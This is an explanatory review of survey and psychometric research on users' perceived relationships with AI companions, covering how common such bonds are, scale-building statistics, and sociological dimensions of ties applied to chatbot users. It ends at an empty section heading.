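# Measuring how users perceive their bonds with AI companions: trust, support, romance and dependence

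## AI companions and how a relationship scale works

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Some are dedicated apps, such as Replika, which launched in 2017 and lets users name an avatar, customize its looks and choose whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner, and Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters. Many others are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Users describe these systems as friends, coaches, therapists and partners. The perceived bond is the relationship as the user experiences and reports it. Researchers have begun to score it with questionnaires, as psychologists have long done for love, trust and loneliness in human relationships. These scores measure only the user's side of the relationship, not whether the AI feels anything.

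Whether a chatbot is sold as a companion or as a general-purpose assistant is a poor guide to how people use it. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users at length. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) asked 467 people who talk to AI for social purposes to name their companion and its platform. General-purpose chatbots accounted for 74.9% of the companions and dedicated companion apps for 19.7%, even though Banks had made a special effort to recruit users of the apps.

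### How common the bonds are

The best estimate from 2026 of how many American adults use AI companions comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet and cut the sample to 4,031 to match the population. The survey defined an "AI companion user" as someone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, personal advice, company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-play or romantic chat. Of the internet-using adults, 27% met this definition, and 1,000 of these users answered the full questionnaire.

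This standard is broad because amusement alone was enough to qualify, and 66% of those who qualified selected it. Only 20% of this group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all internet-using adults.

The share of people who report having an AI friend depends on how the question is worded, even among the same 1,000 respondents. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when the other options were a tool or mostly a tool. When asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. And 42% agreed with the statement "I think of my interactions with AI as a kind of friendship". Scaled up to all internet-using adults, these results put the share with an AI friend between 5% and 11%, depending on the question. Wording also affected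 answers about loneliness, which 20% selected as a reason for recent use, while 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. In written comments released by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), one person called AI "my companion but I wouldn't say 'friend,'" a bond that a yes-or-no question about friendship would miss.

Surveys elsewhere use other definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable with the American 27%. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 whether they had ever used an AI companion, giving Replika and Character.AI as examples, and 20.2% said yes. Of those, nearly a third had tried one only once or twice, and about 44%, or some 9% of the whole sample, used one at least weekly. Even that 9% is probably too high for Britain as a whole, because 92.7% of the sample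 had used a chatbot of some kind, against 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC. The rate may be higher among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 33% of more than 16,000 young people in an international Gallup survey said they had an AI companion.

A better measure than a single question would have practical uses. Clinicians and app makers would like to identify users whose attachment is harming them. In the Elon survey, 20% of respondents had used AI to assess whether their own AI use was healthy or dependent. Companies need to know how a product change affects users' existing bonds. Manoli and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, then temporarily restored it in response to user complaints. A better measure could also help settle the public dispute over whether chatbots help or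 hurt the people who turn to them for social and mental health support. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reported that more Americans think they hurt than help, but that is an opinion about other people's experience. The conversations are mostly private, as Newsday pointed out in its story on the Elon survey, so much of the evidence has to come from asking users.

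### Building a scale

A scale is a set of questions or statements, called items, whose answers researchers combine into a score. The score is meant to measure a construct, which is something nobody can observe directly, such as trust or closeness. Using several items partly cancels out the quirks of any one wording. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides the work into nine steps, from defining the construct to testing the finished scale. Banks's scale of machine companionship is a good example of these steps because the paper reports the awkward results along with the good ones.

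Developing a relationship scale starts with defining what it will measure. Banks used a definition from earlier work with Li: machine companionship is a coordinated connection between a human and a machine that unfolds over time, that the user experiences as positive, and that is autotelic, meaning that the user values it for its own sake. This gave five facets to write items for: two parties, coordination, time, positive feeling and intrinsic value. Boateng and colleagues warn that too narrow a definition leaves out part of the construct, while a loose one includes neighbouring constructs.

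The next step is to write a pool of candidate items. Researchers are usually advised to draw on both the research literature and the words of the people being studied, and to write at least twice as many items as the final scale will need. Banks wrote 54 items based on published studies and public forum discussions of AI companionship. Each item completes the phrase "My connection with [Name]", with the companion's name filled in, and respondents rate it on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

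Four expert reviewers then read the pool, and Banks cut it to 44 items. Banks removed items that did not clearly fit a facet and all the reversed items, where agreement would signal less companionship. The reason for dropping the reversed items was that feeling alone is not the true opposite of being together. That is fair, but some people tend to agree with whatever is in front of them, and if every item points the same way, that habit alone will make the answers correlate. Boateng and colleagues also recommend interviews in which 5 to 15 people think aloud as they answer draft questions. This seems especially worthwhile for AI companions. One of Banks's items is that the connection "involves mutual care", which a user might take as a claim about the machine's feelings or only as a description of how the chats come across.

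A common rule of thumb is to survey ten people per item. Banks surveyed 467 people on the 44 items and asked each to paste in two conversations as proof that their companion existed.

Researchers run **exploratory factor analysis** after collecting the answers. Suppose that people who find their connection fulfilling also tend to find it inspiring. A simple explanation is that both answers reflect one unobserved quantity, called a factor. Researchers use the analysis to look for the smallest number of factors that account reasonably well for the correlations among all the items, without deciding beforehand which items belong together. Each item gets a loading on each factor, a number usually between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the item follows the factor. In a scale with one factor, the square of the loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for, so a loading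 of 0.60 means 36%. Many researchers keep items that load at 0.40 or above. Banks required at least 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.40 on any other, dropped the items that failed, and ran the analysis again.

After three rounds, 12 items remained, grouped into two factors. Seven describe a connection that is fulfilling, inspiring, collaborative or makes the user better. Banks named this factor Eudaimonic Exchange ("eudaimonic" refers to growth and meaning, as opposed to mere pleasure). The other five, which Banks named Connective Coordination, concern being in each other's presence, focusing on one another, experiencing things together, mutual care and a strong bond. Banks chose these names after reading the items that the statistical analysis had grouped together. The initial items covered five facets, but none of the items about time survived, although the definition describes the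 connection as unfolding over time, and only one item about intrinsic value did.

**Confirmatory factor analysis** needs a new sample because some items in the first sample correlated by chance, and testing the structure on the same answers would count those chance correlations as evidence. Banks recruited another 249 users for this step. This time the researcher decides in advance which item belongs to which factor, calculates the correlations that this model implies, and compares them with the correlations in the data. Nearly every such paper reports the same three indices of fit.

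| Index | What it is | Usual cut-off | Banks's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model in which no items correlate; 1 is perfect | 0.95 or more is good, 0.90 passable | 0.942 |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom; 0 is perfect | 0.06 or less is good, 0.08 passable, above 0.10 poor | 0.098 |
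| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical gap between an actual correlation and the one the model implies; 0 is perfect | 0.08 or less | 0.051 |

RMSEA is the least intuitive of these, and Banks's figures show how it works. The starting point is chi-square (χ²), an overall measure of misfit that tends to equal the degrees of freedom (df) when the model is right. The degrees of freedom are, roughly, the number of independent ways in which the data could have contradicted the model. With N people,

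RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Banks reports a χ² of 179.97 with 53 degrees of freedom in a sample of 249 people, so RMSEA is the square root of 126.97 / 13,144, or 0.098. Banks calls this adequate but not ideal, which seems generous, since the whole 90% confidence interval (0.083 to 0.114) is above the limit for a passable fit. CFI just misses the stricter cut-off, and SRMR passes comfortably. These cut-offs are conventions, and a scale that misses one can still be useful, but the structure of this scale is provisional.

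Because the two factors correlate at 0.77 in the new sample, Banks also tried a single-factor model, which fitted much worse. (The paper gives its RMSEA as 1.015, surely a misprint; the chi-square figures imply about 0.17.) So the two factors are distinguishable, though they share about 59% of their variance.

In the last stage, validation, researchers check whether scores are related to other measures as expected. Some of Banks's predictions held up. People who described their companion as a friend, sibling, spouse or romantic partner averaged 4.90 out of 7 on Connective Coordination, against 3.18 for those who described it as an assistant, collaborator or employee. Other predictions failed. Users with high scores were expected to care less about how effective and efficient the companion is, on the theory that people value companionship for its own sake, but those with high scores on Eudaimonic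 Exchange cared much more (a standardised coefficient of 0.78). Neither factor was related to how many months ago the user had created the companion. Banks concludes that there may be two templates for companionship, one of them partly instrumental. A less flattering reading is that Eudaimonic Exchange partly measures satisfaction with a useful product, since a person could also call a good language course satisfying and collaborative, and say it "makes me better".

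### Alpha and omega

The statistic that readers of this literature will meet most often is Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951 as a measure of internal consistency, or how closely the items of a scale agree. Researchers often report it by default, as *Measures of public attitudes towards science*, a scoping review, notes of its own field. In its standardised form alpha depends on only two things, the number of items *k* and their mean correlation *r*:

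α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

If the items in a scale have a mean correlation of 0.5, Cronbach's alpha is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, for five items and 6 / 6.5, or 0.92, for twelve. Alpha is higher for the longer scale only because it has more items, since they are no more closely related. Twelve items with a mean correlation of only 0.3 reach 0.84, slightly higher than the five items with a mean of 0.5. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011) reports acceptable values from 0.70 to 0.95, and adds that a value above 0.90 may mean that some items are the same question in different words.

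A high alpha does not show that a scale has one factor. A scale could have twelve items in two blocks, six about trust and six about romance. If the items correlate at 0.6 within each block and not at all between blocks, the scale covers two unrelated things. Of the 66 pairs of items, 30 fall within a block, so the mean correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.82, which most journals would accept. Zakariya (2022), in *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*, makes the same criticism of education research, where people often take a high alpha as proof of a single construct.

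A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures what it is named after. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different items are related. If a "trust" scale consisted of twelve statements about how pleasant a chatbot is to talk to, the answers would be closely related and alpha would be high, even though the scale measured pleasantness rather than trust.

McDonald's omega is the usual alternative to alpha. Researchers calculate it from the factor loadings, so it allows some items to reflect the factor more strongly than others. Alpha treats all items alike and tends to underestimate reliability when they differ. *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* explains that omega assumes a single factor and is a fair estimate of reliability only if that model fits the data. Banks correctly calculated omega separately for each factor and got 0.93 for the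 one with seven items and 0.92 for the one with five. Those values are high enough for so few items to raise the suspicion that some are redundant.

### Five tests for a scale

Five tests cover most of what one would want to know before believing a score for a bond with an AI companion.

*Internal consistency* is the agreement among the items of one scale, and researchers report it as alpha or omega. If the value is below about 0.70, the items have too little in common for their sum to mean much. A higher value justifies testing the scale further but is not enough to validate it.

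*Discriminant validity* is evidence that two scales measure different things. If scores for trust and closeness correlate at 0.9, both scales are probably measuring the same feeling. Researchers check the correlation and test whether a model with separate factors fits the data better than one that merges them.

*Stability over time*, or test-retest reliability, means that people whose bond has not changed get about the same score when they answer again some weeks later. This is harder to judge with an AI companion than with a spouse, because a software update can change the companion overnight. A lower score may then reflect a real change in the bond or only measurement error.

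*Measurement invariance* between human and AI partners means that the scale works the same way for both, so their scores can be compared. Researchers fit the same factor model to answers about people and about machines, then test whether the loadings, and next the starting level of each item, are equal across the two. If they aren't, a 5 out of 7 for a husband and a 5 out of 7 for a chatbot may not reflect the same level of what the scale measures.

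*Criterion validity* is evidence that a score relates to something outside the questionnaire that it should relate to, such as hours of use recorded by the app or what a person does when the service shuts down. The strictest version requires comparison with a gold standard, and none exists for a bond with a machine. Banks found that people with higher scores spent more hours a week with their companion, but users estimated those hours themselves in the same questionnaire.

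## How sociologists describe ties along several dimensions

Sociologists call a relationship between two people a tie, and the quality of ties they have studied most is strength. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) gives the classic definition of strength as a "probably linear" combination of time, emotional intensity, intimacy (mutual confiding) and the services the two people do for each other. Granovetter left later researchers to decide how to measure and weight these four. He also assumed that ties are positive and equally strong from both sides, which hardly suits a bond with a machine. His argument was about networks. Close friends tend to have friends in common, so news from outside a circle usually comes through acquaintances. For this argument, readers only had to agree roughly on whether a tie is strong, weak or absent.

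The strength of a tie does not fully describe the relationship. *Coloring in the Links* (Deri, Rappaz and colleagues, 2018) points out that a parent and a romantic partner can be equally close, yet the two relationships are very different. Strong ties also provide different kinds of help. Parents give money but rarely companionship, while friends do the reverse.

Aiello, Joglekar and Quercia (2022), in *Multidimensional Tie Strength and Economic Development*, measured how much information is lost when tie strength is treated as a single quantity. They studied 12.8 million ties among 630,000 Reddit users whose US state they could infer, and used a text classifier to identify messages that passed on knowledge or offered support. Pairs who exchanged knowledge wrote to each other about as often as pairs who exchanged support, so the two kinds of tie could not be distinguished by frequency of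 contact. Yet only about 2% of the ties in either group were also in the other. The researchers then tried to predict income per head in 44 states. Population density alone explained 26% of the variation. Adding the geographic spread of people's contacts, weighted by how often they wrote, raised this to 30%. Using the spread of knowledge ties and support ties instead raised it to 62%.

That last figure probably looks somewhat better than it should, because it comes from only 44 states and is the best result of any combination of dimensions. Frequency is also only a rough measure of the first of Granovetter's four ingredients. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using frequency as a shortcut, as most network researchers do, than against the original definition.

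### Dimensions that people perceive

One alternative to a single number is to ask people to rate many relationships and see which differences matter most. Wish, Deutsch and Kaplan (1976), in *Perceived dimensions of interpersonal relations*, had people rate relationships, such as that between husband and wife, on many scales with opposite descriptions at either end. They analysed the ratings with multidimensional scaling, a method that places similar things close together on a map and leaves the researcher to interpret its axes. They found four:

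- cooperative and friendly, or competitive and hostile
- equal or unequal
- intense or superficial
- socioemotional and informal, or task-oriented and formal

Tie strength resembles intensity, one of the four dimensions on which raters judged relationships. The others are friendliness, informality and equality. A small child's bond with a parent and an adult's bond with a lover would probably score alike on every dimension except equality, where they would be far apart. The relative importance of the four dimensions varied with the raters' backgrounds.

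The broadest recent study of this kind is by Cheng, Popal and colleagues (2025), in *The conceptual structure of human relationships across modern and historical cultures*. They collected 30 features of relationships from 15 earlier theories and had 1,065 Americans use them to rate 159 relationships, from siblings to bully and victim. Five dimensions accounted for 82% of the variation in the average ratings. *Formality* separates co-workers from a parent and infant. *Activeness* separates spouses, who are close and often in contact, from distant relatives. *Valence* runs from friendly to hostile. *Equality* separates equals, such as pen friends, from unequal pairs, such as a politician and supporter. *Exchange* separates relationships in which people trade money, goods or services from those in which they exchange things like love or information. The first four resemble those of Wish and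 colleagues, whose results Cheng and colleagues also replicated in a pilot study.

The same five dimensions appeared among 17,686 people in 19 countries and regions. They also fitted the answers of 229 Mosuo, members of a small matrilineal farming society in south-west China. Cultures placed some relationships differently on these dimensions. Americans rated ancestor and descendant as distant, apparently because the two can never meet, while Chinese raters gave more weight to psychological closeness and rated them as closer.

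This is strong evidence about how people think of relationships in general, but it is less useful for measuring a particular bond. Cheng and colleagues told their raters to rely on common knowledge, not their own experience, and then averaged the answers. The resulting dimensions are good at distinguishing a spouse from a stranger but may be poor at distinguishing one person's marriage from another's. Research on AI companions needs to make the second kind of distinction, because every respondent is rating the same kind of partner. People in the cross-cultural study rated trust, attachment and expressions of love, among other features, but none of these three formed its own dimension. Cheng and colleagues leave developing a test for individuals to future research.

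### Kinds of relationship

Other researchers have looked for distinct kinds of relationship instead of axes. The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed four "relational models", which Zakharin and Bates (2023), in *Relational models theory*, summarise:

- In *communal sharing*, people treat what they have as common property and help each other without keeping track.
- In *authority ranking*, people accept a hierarchy, and those at the top expect a larger share.
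- In *equality matching*, they keep count and even things out over time, as in a babysitting co-op. Taking an eye for an eye also belongs here.
- In *market pricing*, what people get is proportional to what they give, as with wages.

Most relationships mix Fiske's models. Children, for example, share their family's food, obey their parents, do their fair share of the chores and sometimes get paid for them. In *Meaning to Relate*, Fiske (2025) still holds that there are four fundamental models.

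Fiske's models describe the rules people follow, while *Different Strokes from Different Folks* (Wellman and Wortley, 1990) examines what people get from one another. It draws on interviews with 29 people in Toronto to distinguish five kinds of support: emotional aid, small services, large services such as child care, financial aid and companionship. Different relationships supplied different kinds, so we cannot tell what support a tie provides just from knowing that it is supportive.

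More than a decade later, Spencer and Pahl interviewed people in depth about their "personal communities" and identified eight types. Associates share a hobby or activity, useful contacts share information and advice, favour friends help with practical things, and fun friends are mainly for fun. Comforters give deep emotional support, and confidants hear personal disclosures. The other two types are helpmates and soulmates. This scheme is perhaps the closest to how people talk about their friends, but it has no category for hostile ties or bosses.

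### Where the ten social dimensions came from

Deri and colleagues wanted a list that covered both what researchers had studied and what ordinary people notice. They began by following citations in both directions from a few well-known works in sociology and social psychology. They added results from Google Scholar and grouped the papers by theme until they all agreed. Five outside experts checked for omissions. After removing papers that only added to more influential ones, the team had 19 publications covering eight dimensions: similarity, support, trust, power, knowledge, identity, status and romance. The grouping depended on judgement, and another team might have divided some of the dimensions differently. Deri and colleagues describe status and power, for example, as complementary aspects of the same kind of exchange.

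The researchers then recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person could give up to three words that best described their relationships, up to three for what mattered most in them, and up to two each for friends, romantic partners, co-workers and parents. Participants gave 1,352 words in total, of which 220 were distinct.

Another 100 people rated how well each of the 220 words described relationships in general, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rater took 8.3 minutes, or little more than two seconds a word. Deri and colleagues treated two words as related if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. "Openness" and "patience", for instance, mean different things, but people may still associate them. An algorithm split the words into two groups, then kept splitting each group until further splits no longer made the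 words within a group more alike.

The first split separated positive words from negative ones. The positive words formed five clusters: romance, support, trust, status and fun. The negative words formed seven, five of which described the absence of the positive qualities, with words such as "untrustworthy" and "boring". The other two were power and conflict. Adding fun and conflict to the eight dimensions from the literature made ten. Similarity, identity and knowledge did not appear in the clusters and are on the list only because researchers had written about them.

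The table gives the short definitions that Choi, Aiello and colleagues used when they trained software to detect the ten dimensions in text (*Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, 2020).

| Dimension | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Exchanging ideas or information; teaching and learning | Literature |
| Similarity | Having interests, motives or outlook in common | Literature |
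| Identity | Feeling that both belong to the same group or community | Literature |
| Power | Having control over what another person does or what happens to them | Both |
| Status (respect) | Giving another person admiration, appreciation or thanks | Both |
| Trust | Being willing to rely on another's actions or judgement | Both |
| Support | Giving emotional or practical help, or companionship | Both |
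| Romance | Intimacy in a sentimental or sexual relationship | Both |
| Fun | Enjoying leisure, laughter and joy | People's own words |
| Conflict | Disagreement or opposing views | People's own words |

Some of these meanings had shifted since 2018. Deri and colleagues defined similarity as having a similar station in life, with examples such as age, gender, industry and salary, while Choi and colleagues defined it by interests and outlook. This matters for AI companions because a chatbot has no age or salary but can easily seem to share a user's outlook. The definition of support is also unclear. Deri and colleagues included small favours and financial aid in it, but when they compared their list with the earlier schemes, they said neither had a counterpart among their ten dimensions.

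Choi and colleagues also overstate how well the list matches people's own words. They write that all the words people supplied fitted into the ten dimensions, and they list popular keywords from the 2018 survey for every dimension, including "teaching" and "expertise" for knowledge. But Deri and colleagues wrote that their survey had produced no words for knowledge, similarity or identity, which they think are the hardest dimensions to put into words. The questions may also have contributed, since asking about parents, partners and friends steers people towards close ties, as Deri and colleagues acknowledge. The omission is a poor reason to leave knowledge out of a study of chatbots, which many people use mainly to find things out.

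The 200 participants came from Canada, Britain and the United States, and 81% were white. Male and female, older and younger, and white and non-white participants associated the words in similar ways (correlations of 0.72 to 0.79). But the raters were again judging relationships in general. Trust and fun are separate clusters because people think of them separately. This does not show that someone can trust a particular friend without enjoying their company.

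### A test on a network of book lovers

Deri and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions help predict who is in contact with whom. They used data from aNobii, a social network for readers with about 80,000 users who had written to one another. They tried to distinguish 100,000 pairs in which one user had written to the other from 100,000 unconnected pairs with a contact in common.

The baseline used only the shape of the network. It took everyone the first user had written to and calculated the share who had written to the second user. For the new method, Deri and colleagues labelled each tie with the dimension that had the most matching words in the messages. They then counted how many of a pair's common contacts were linked to the first user by support, how many by trust, and so on. They could use only seven dimensions because they had no words for the other three.

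They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the method gives a connected pair a higher score than an unconnected one. Guessing would give 0.5. The baseline reached 0.755, the dimensions 0.803, and the two together 0.841. Support and respect contributed most. Power, romance and conflict contributed very little, perhaps because the website was about books.

So the labels seem to contain some information that the shape of the network does not, but it is hard to say how much. The baseline is a proportion and the new method uses counts, so part of the gain may come from the number of contacts two people share rather than from the labels. Running the method again with shuffled labels would have settled this, but Deri and colleagues report no such check. The word matching is also crude, as they acknowledge, because a message that contains the word "trust" may be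 a complaint about a lack of it. The test also doesn't show whether ten is the right number of dimensions.

### Dependence as the other side of power

Dependence is not among the ten dimensions, although it is one of the main worries about AI companions. Words about obligation and monetary dependency fell into the cluster for power, and "dependability" is one of the keywords for trust, though finding someone reliable is different from needing them.

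There is a good theoretical reason for putting dependence next to power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that nobody is powerful in general, only in relation to someone else, and that this power comes from the other person's dependence. In Emerson's definition, A's dependence on B increases with how much A wants something that B can provide, and decreases with how easily A could get it elsewhere, taking into account the cost of doing so. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson then sets the two equal:

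Pab = Dba

Here Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. A second equation, Pba = Dab, covers the opposite direction.

Emerson's example is two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally and will probably take turns choosing what to play. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now has an alternative, so A's dependence on B (Dab) falls, and B's power over A falls with it. B still needs A as much as before. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate, without either child necessarily understanding why.

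The balance can return in four ways. B can lose interest in playing or find other playmates. A can come to value B's company more, for example because B offers admiration. Or A can lose the other playmate, if B and the third child band together and deal with A as a pair.

In Emerson's sense, one person's dependence on another is the other's power over them, and it is not in itself unhealthy. Emerson counts friendship between playmates and love between parent and child among its forms. Two people can depend on each other heavily without either having more power. Clinicians usually use the word more narrowly, for reliance that a person cannot control or that does harm. Someone whose only regular company is a nightly phone call from a daughter is highly dependent in Emerson's sense but may be well. Someone who has plenty of friends but cannot stop talking to a chatbot until four every morning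 has alternatives and may still have a clinical problem. The two kinds of dependence overlap, but neither implies the other, so they need separate measures.

Asking users how much power their companion has over them would be a poor measure of both power and dependence. In Emerson's theory, power is a potential that becomes visible only when one side demands something the other resists, so a companion that never asks for anything may not seem powerful. The user may discover the dependence only when the company raises the price or withdraws a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In that case, the power belongs to the company, not the chatbot. Emerson also describes "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes their values so that giving in hurts less. A person might therefore report no discomfort while being as dependent as ever.

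Researchers could measure dependence more directly by asking how much someone wants what the companion provides and how easily they could get it from somebody else. The answers need not correlate, since a person may badly want company and have plenty of it, or have none and hardly mind. A low Cronbach's alpha across the two questions would then not be a fault, because they measure separate causes of dependence rather than two signs of one underlying feeling. Emerson saw no reason to require that different measures of the same theoretical concept correlate, whereas factor analysis uses correlations between measures to infer a shared underlying factor.

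### From sorting ties to scoring them

Most of these schemes are typologies, which sort ties into kinds. *The Feeling of "Face" in Confucian Society* describes another typology, Hwang's, which divides Chinese relationships into expressive ties with family, mixed ties with acquaintances outside the immediate family, and instrumental ties between strangers who deal with each other for a specific purpose. Different rules apply to each kind, and family members are supposed to give to each other according to need. A typology like this can be illuminating without measuring anything, whereas a validated scale has to give each tie a score that holds up when tested.

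A relationship can have several of the ten social dimensions at once. Deri and colleagues produced names and word lists for the dimensions, but no tested questionnaire. They also built a website, Tinghy, where people describe each of their Twitter contacts with one to three of the dimensions. Choi and colleagues report that 684 people had labelled 5,217 ties by 2020. Choosing "trust" doesn't indicate how much trust there is, and people may leave it out only because they found three other dimensions more important.

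A typology can be hard to turn into a scale, as Fiske's four models show. Haslam and Fiske wrote a 33-item questionnaire for them and tried it on 42 people in the 1990s. A model with four correlated factors fitted better than the alternatives, but still very badly (RMSEA of 0.243). Zakharin and Bates later tested the same items on 347 people in Britain. The four sets of items had alphas between 0.72 and 0.86, which are normally acceptable, but the four-factor model fitted badly (CFI of 0.738). Eight items were more strongly related to another factor than to the one they were written for. A model using only the 12 best items fitted fairly well in this sample but worse in a new one.

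A larger study of 617 people produced a version that worked, with five items for each model. It fitted about equally well among another 615 people (CFI = 0.955, RMSEA = 0.043). Communal sharing and equality matching were still hard to separate, correlating at 0.80 in one sample and 0.85 in the other, although merging them made the fit worse. Both correlations were higher than the 0.77 between the two factors in Banks's scale.

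The successful version also needed a general factor that influenced the answers to all 20 items. Zakharin and Bates found no sign that this factor reflected authoritarian attitudes or a wish to make a good impression. Scores on it were highest for close friends and lowest for managers and employers, which suggests that it reflects closeness, though the type of relationship explained only 6.2% of the differences in scores. If closeness affects the answers to most questions about a relationship, scores for trust, support and romance will correlate partly for that reason, and researchers will have to separate it out before treating those scores as distinct.

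## Applying the sociological dimensions to AI companions

Some researchers apply schemes like these to conversational AI by asking users to rate the relationship. Others have paid readers or software label what people write about it. Ratings and labels can differ even when both are done carefully, because a rating reflects how a user sees the whole relationship, while a label is an outside interpretation of a few sentences.

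### Asking the owners of voice assistants

Tschopp, Gieselmann and Sassenberg (2023), in *Servant by default?*, were the first to apply Fiske's four relational models to users of conversational AI. They surveyed 729 frequent users, most of them British, 367 in June 2021 and 362 in November 2022. In the first round, 63.5% answered about Alexa, 23.2% about Google Assistant and 12% about Siri. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the results describe how people saw an earlier kind of assistant, used for tasks such as setting timers and switching on lights.

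Tschopp and colleagues kept 17 of the 33 items in Haslam and Fiske's questionnaire, dropping those that seemed not to apply to a machine, and tested the wording on fifteen people with IT expertise. Users then rated on a seven-point scale how true each item was of their assistant. The answers fell into three factors instead of four, because communal sharing and equality matching merged into one, which the researchers named peer bonding.

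| Factor | Example item | Mean, 2021 | Mean, 2022 | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority ranking | "You are like leader and follower" | 4.74 | 4.86 | 0.70, 0.80 |
| Market pricing | "You expect the same return on your investment other people get" | 4.29 | 4.35 | 0.68, 0.67 |
| Peer bonding | "The two of you belong together" | 2.46 | 2.42 | 0.86, 0.90 |

Users thus saw the relationship as one between master and assistant, or as an exchange, much more than as companionship. This order was the same in both rounds and did not depend on whether the survey called the device a "voice assistant" or a "conversational AI". The three-factor model fitted passably in both rounds (CFI of 0.94 and 0.93).

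The merging of two of Fiske's models is harder to interpret. Tschopp and colleagues conclude that people make fewer distinctions about machines than about other people. But Zakharin and Bates found the same two models hard to separate in human relationships, where they correlated at 0.80 or more. The choice of items may also have contributed. One discarded item was about dividing things into equal shares, which is close to the core of equality matching, and one retained item was about being "like peers". Some of the remaining items also seem to have puzzled people. In the first round, "one person, one vote" was grouped with authority ranking, which is nearly the opposite of what it means.

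The authority items also don't specify who is in charge. "One is above the other in a kind of hierarchy" would be true both of a user who orders Alexa about and of a user who obeys a domineering companion. The first reading is the obvious one for Alexa, but a survey of companion users would need separate items for the user's authority over the companion and the companion's authority over the user.

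Once the researchers controlled for the other two factors, trust had almost no correlation with peer bonding (0.05) and a weak one with market pricing (0.19). However, their trust scale came from research on automation and measured whether users found the system dependable and reliable, which people can also believe of a household appliance. Peer bonding correlated much more strongly with psychological closeness (0.59) and with seeing the assistant as humanlike (0.50). The correlation with closeness is partly due to overlap between the measures, since one of the two closeness items was whether the assistant "is similar to me". The researchers acknowledge that the first round of data was exploratory, because they derived their main predictions after collecting it.

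### Reading the dimensions from Reddit posts

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find the ten social dimensions in accounts of AI companions. The researchers collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, up to October 2025. About 62% came from r/replika and 28% from r/CharacterAI, where they took only posts with a popularity score above 25. The other communities included r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/therapyGPT.

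Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, first extracted every passage in which a user described an exchange with a companion. It found 8,207, which came from at most 4% of the posts. For each interaction, the model then completed the sentence "AI is like [role] because [reason]" and selected whichever of the ten dimensions applied. Software grouped the interactions into 18 clusters by the similarity of their reasons, and the researchers merged these by hand into ten roles.

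| Role | Share of interactions | Approximate number | Notable dimensions besides support | Notable addiction signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 36% | 2,950 | – | Life disruption 17% |
| Romantic partner | 31% | 2,540 | Romance 30% | Mood modification 38%, temperament modification 29%, attachment 15% |
| Coach | 13% | 1,070 | Knowledge 40% | Life disruption 25% |
| Guardian | 5% | 400 | Power 10% | Life disruption 19% |
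| Therapist | 5% | 420 | Knowledge 30%, trust | – |
| Artist | 5% | 410 | Fun 16% | – |
| Twin | 2% | 160 | Identity 19% | – |
| Soulmate | 2% | 140 | Romance 34%, identity 13% | Temperament modification 32% |
| Philosopher | 0.8% | 70 | Knowledge 49% | – |
| Caretaker | 0.7% | 50 | Trust | – |

Support was the most common dimension in every role and appeared in 73% of all interactions. Much of this result comes from the method, so the figure doesn't measure how much of companionship is support. The model selected passages using a prompt to look for exchanges in which the AI "adapts to and supports the user's emotional, cognitive or social needs". The same model then labelled most of these passages as showing support, although it had selected them partly for being supportive.

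Some of the smaller differences between roles are within the margin of error. The 34% for romance among soulmates is based on only about 140 interactions and has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so soulmates may be no more romantic than romantic partners. Agarwal and colleagues report that the dimensions differ by role with a p-value of 0.00001, but a chi-square test requires observations to be independent and counted only once. Here one interaction could have several dimensions, and one post could supply several interactions. The large gaps, such as the one between philosophers and romantic partners in knowledge, are more believable than the p-value.

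Only 30% of interactions with a romantic partner were labeled romantic, but this does not mean that 70% of these users felt no romance. The label applies to a single exchange, and most exchanges between couples aren't romantic either. A husband who reminds his wife to take an umbrella is offering support, even if their marriage is romantic. The model also inferred the companion's role from the passage and was told to choose only one, so the user may never have called the companion a partner.

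### How the prompt changed the definitions

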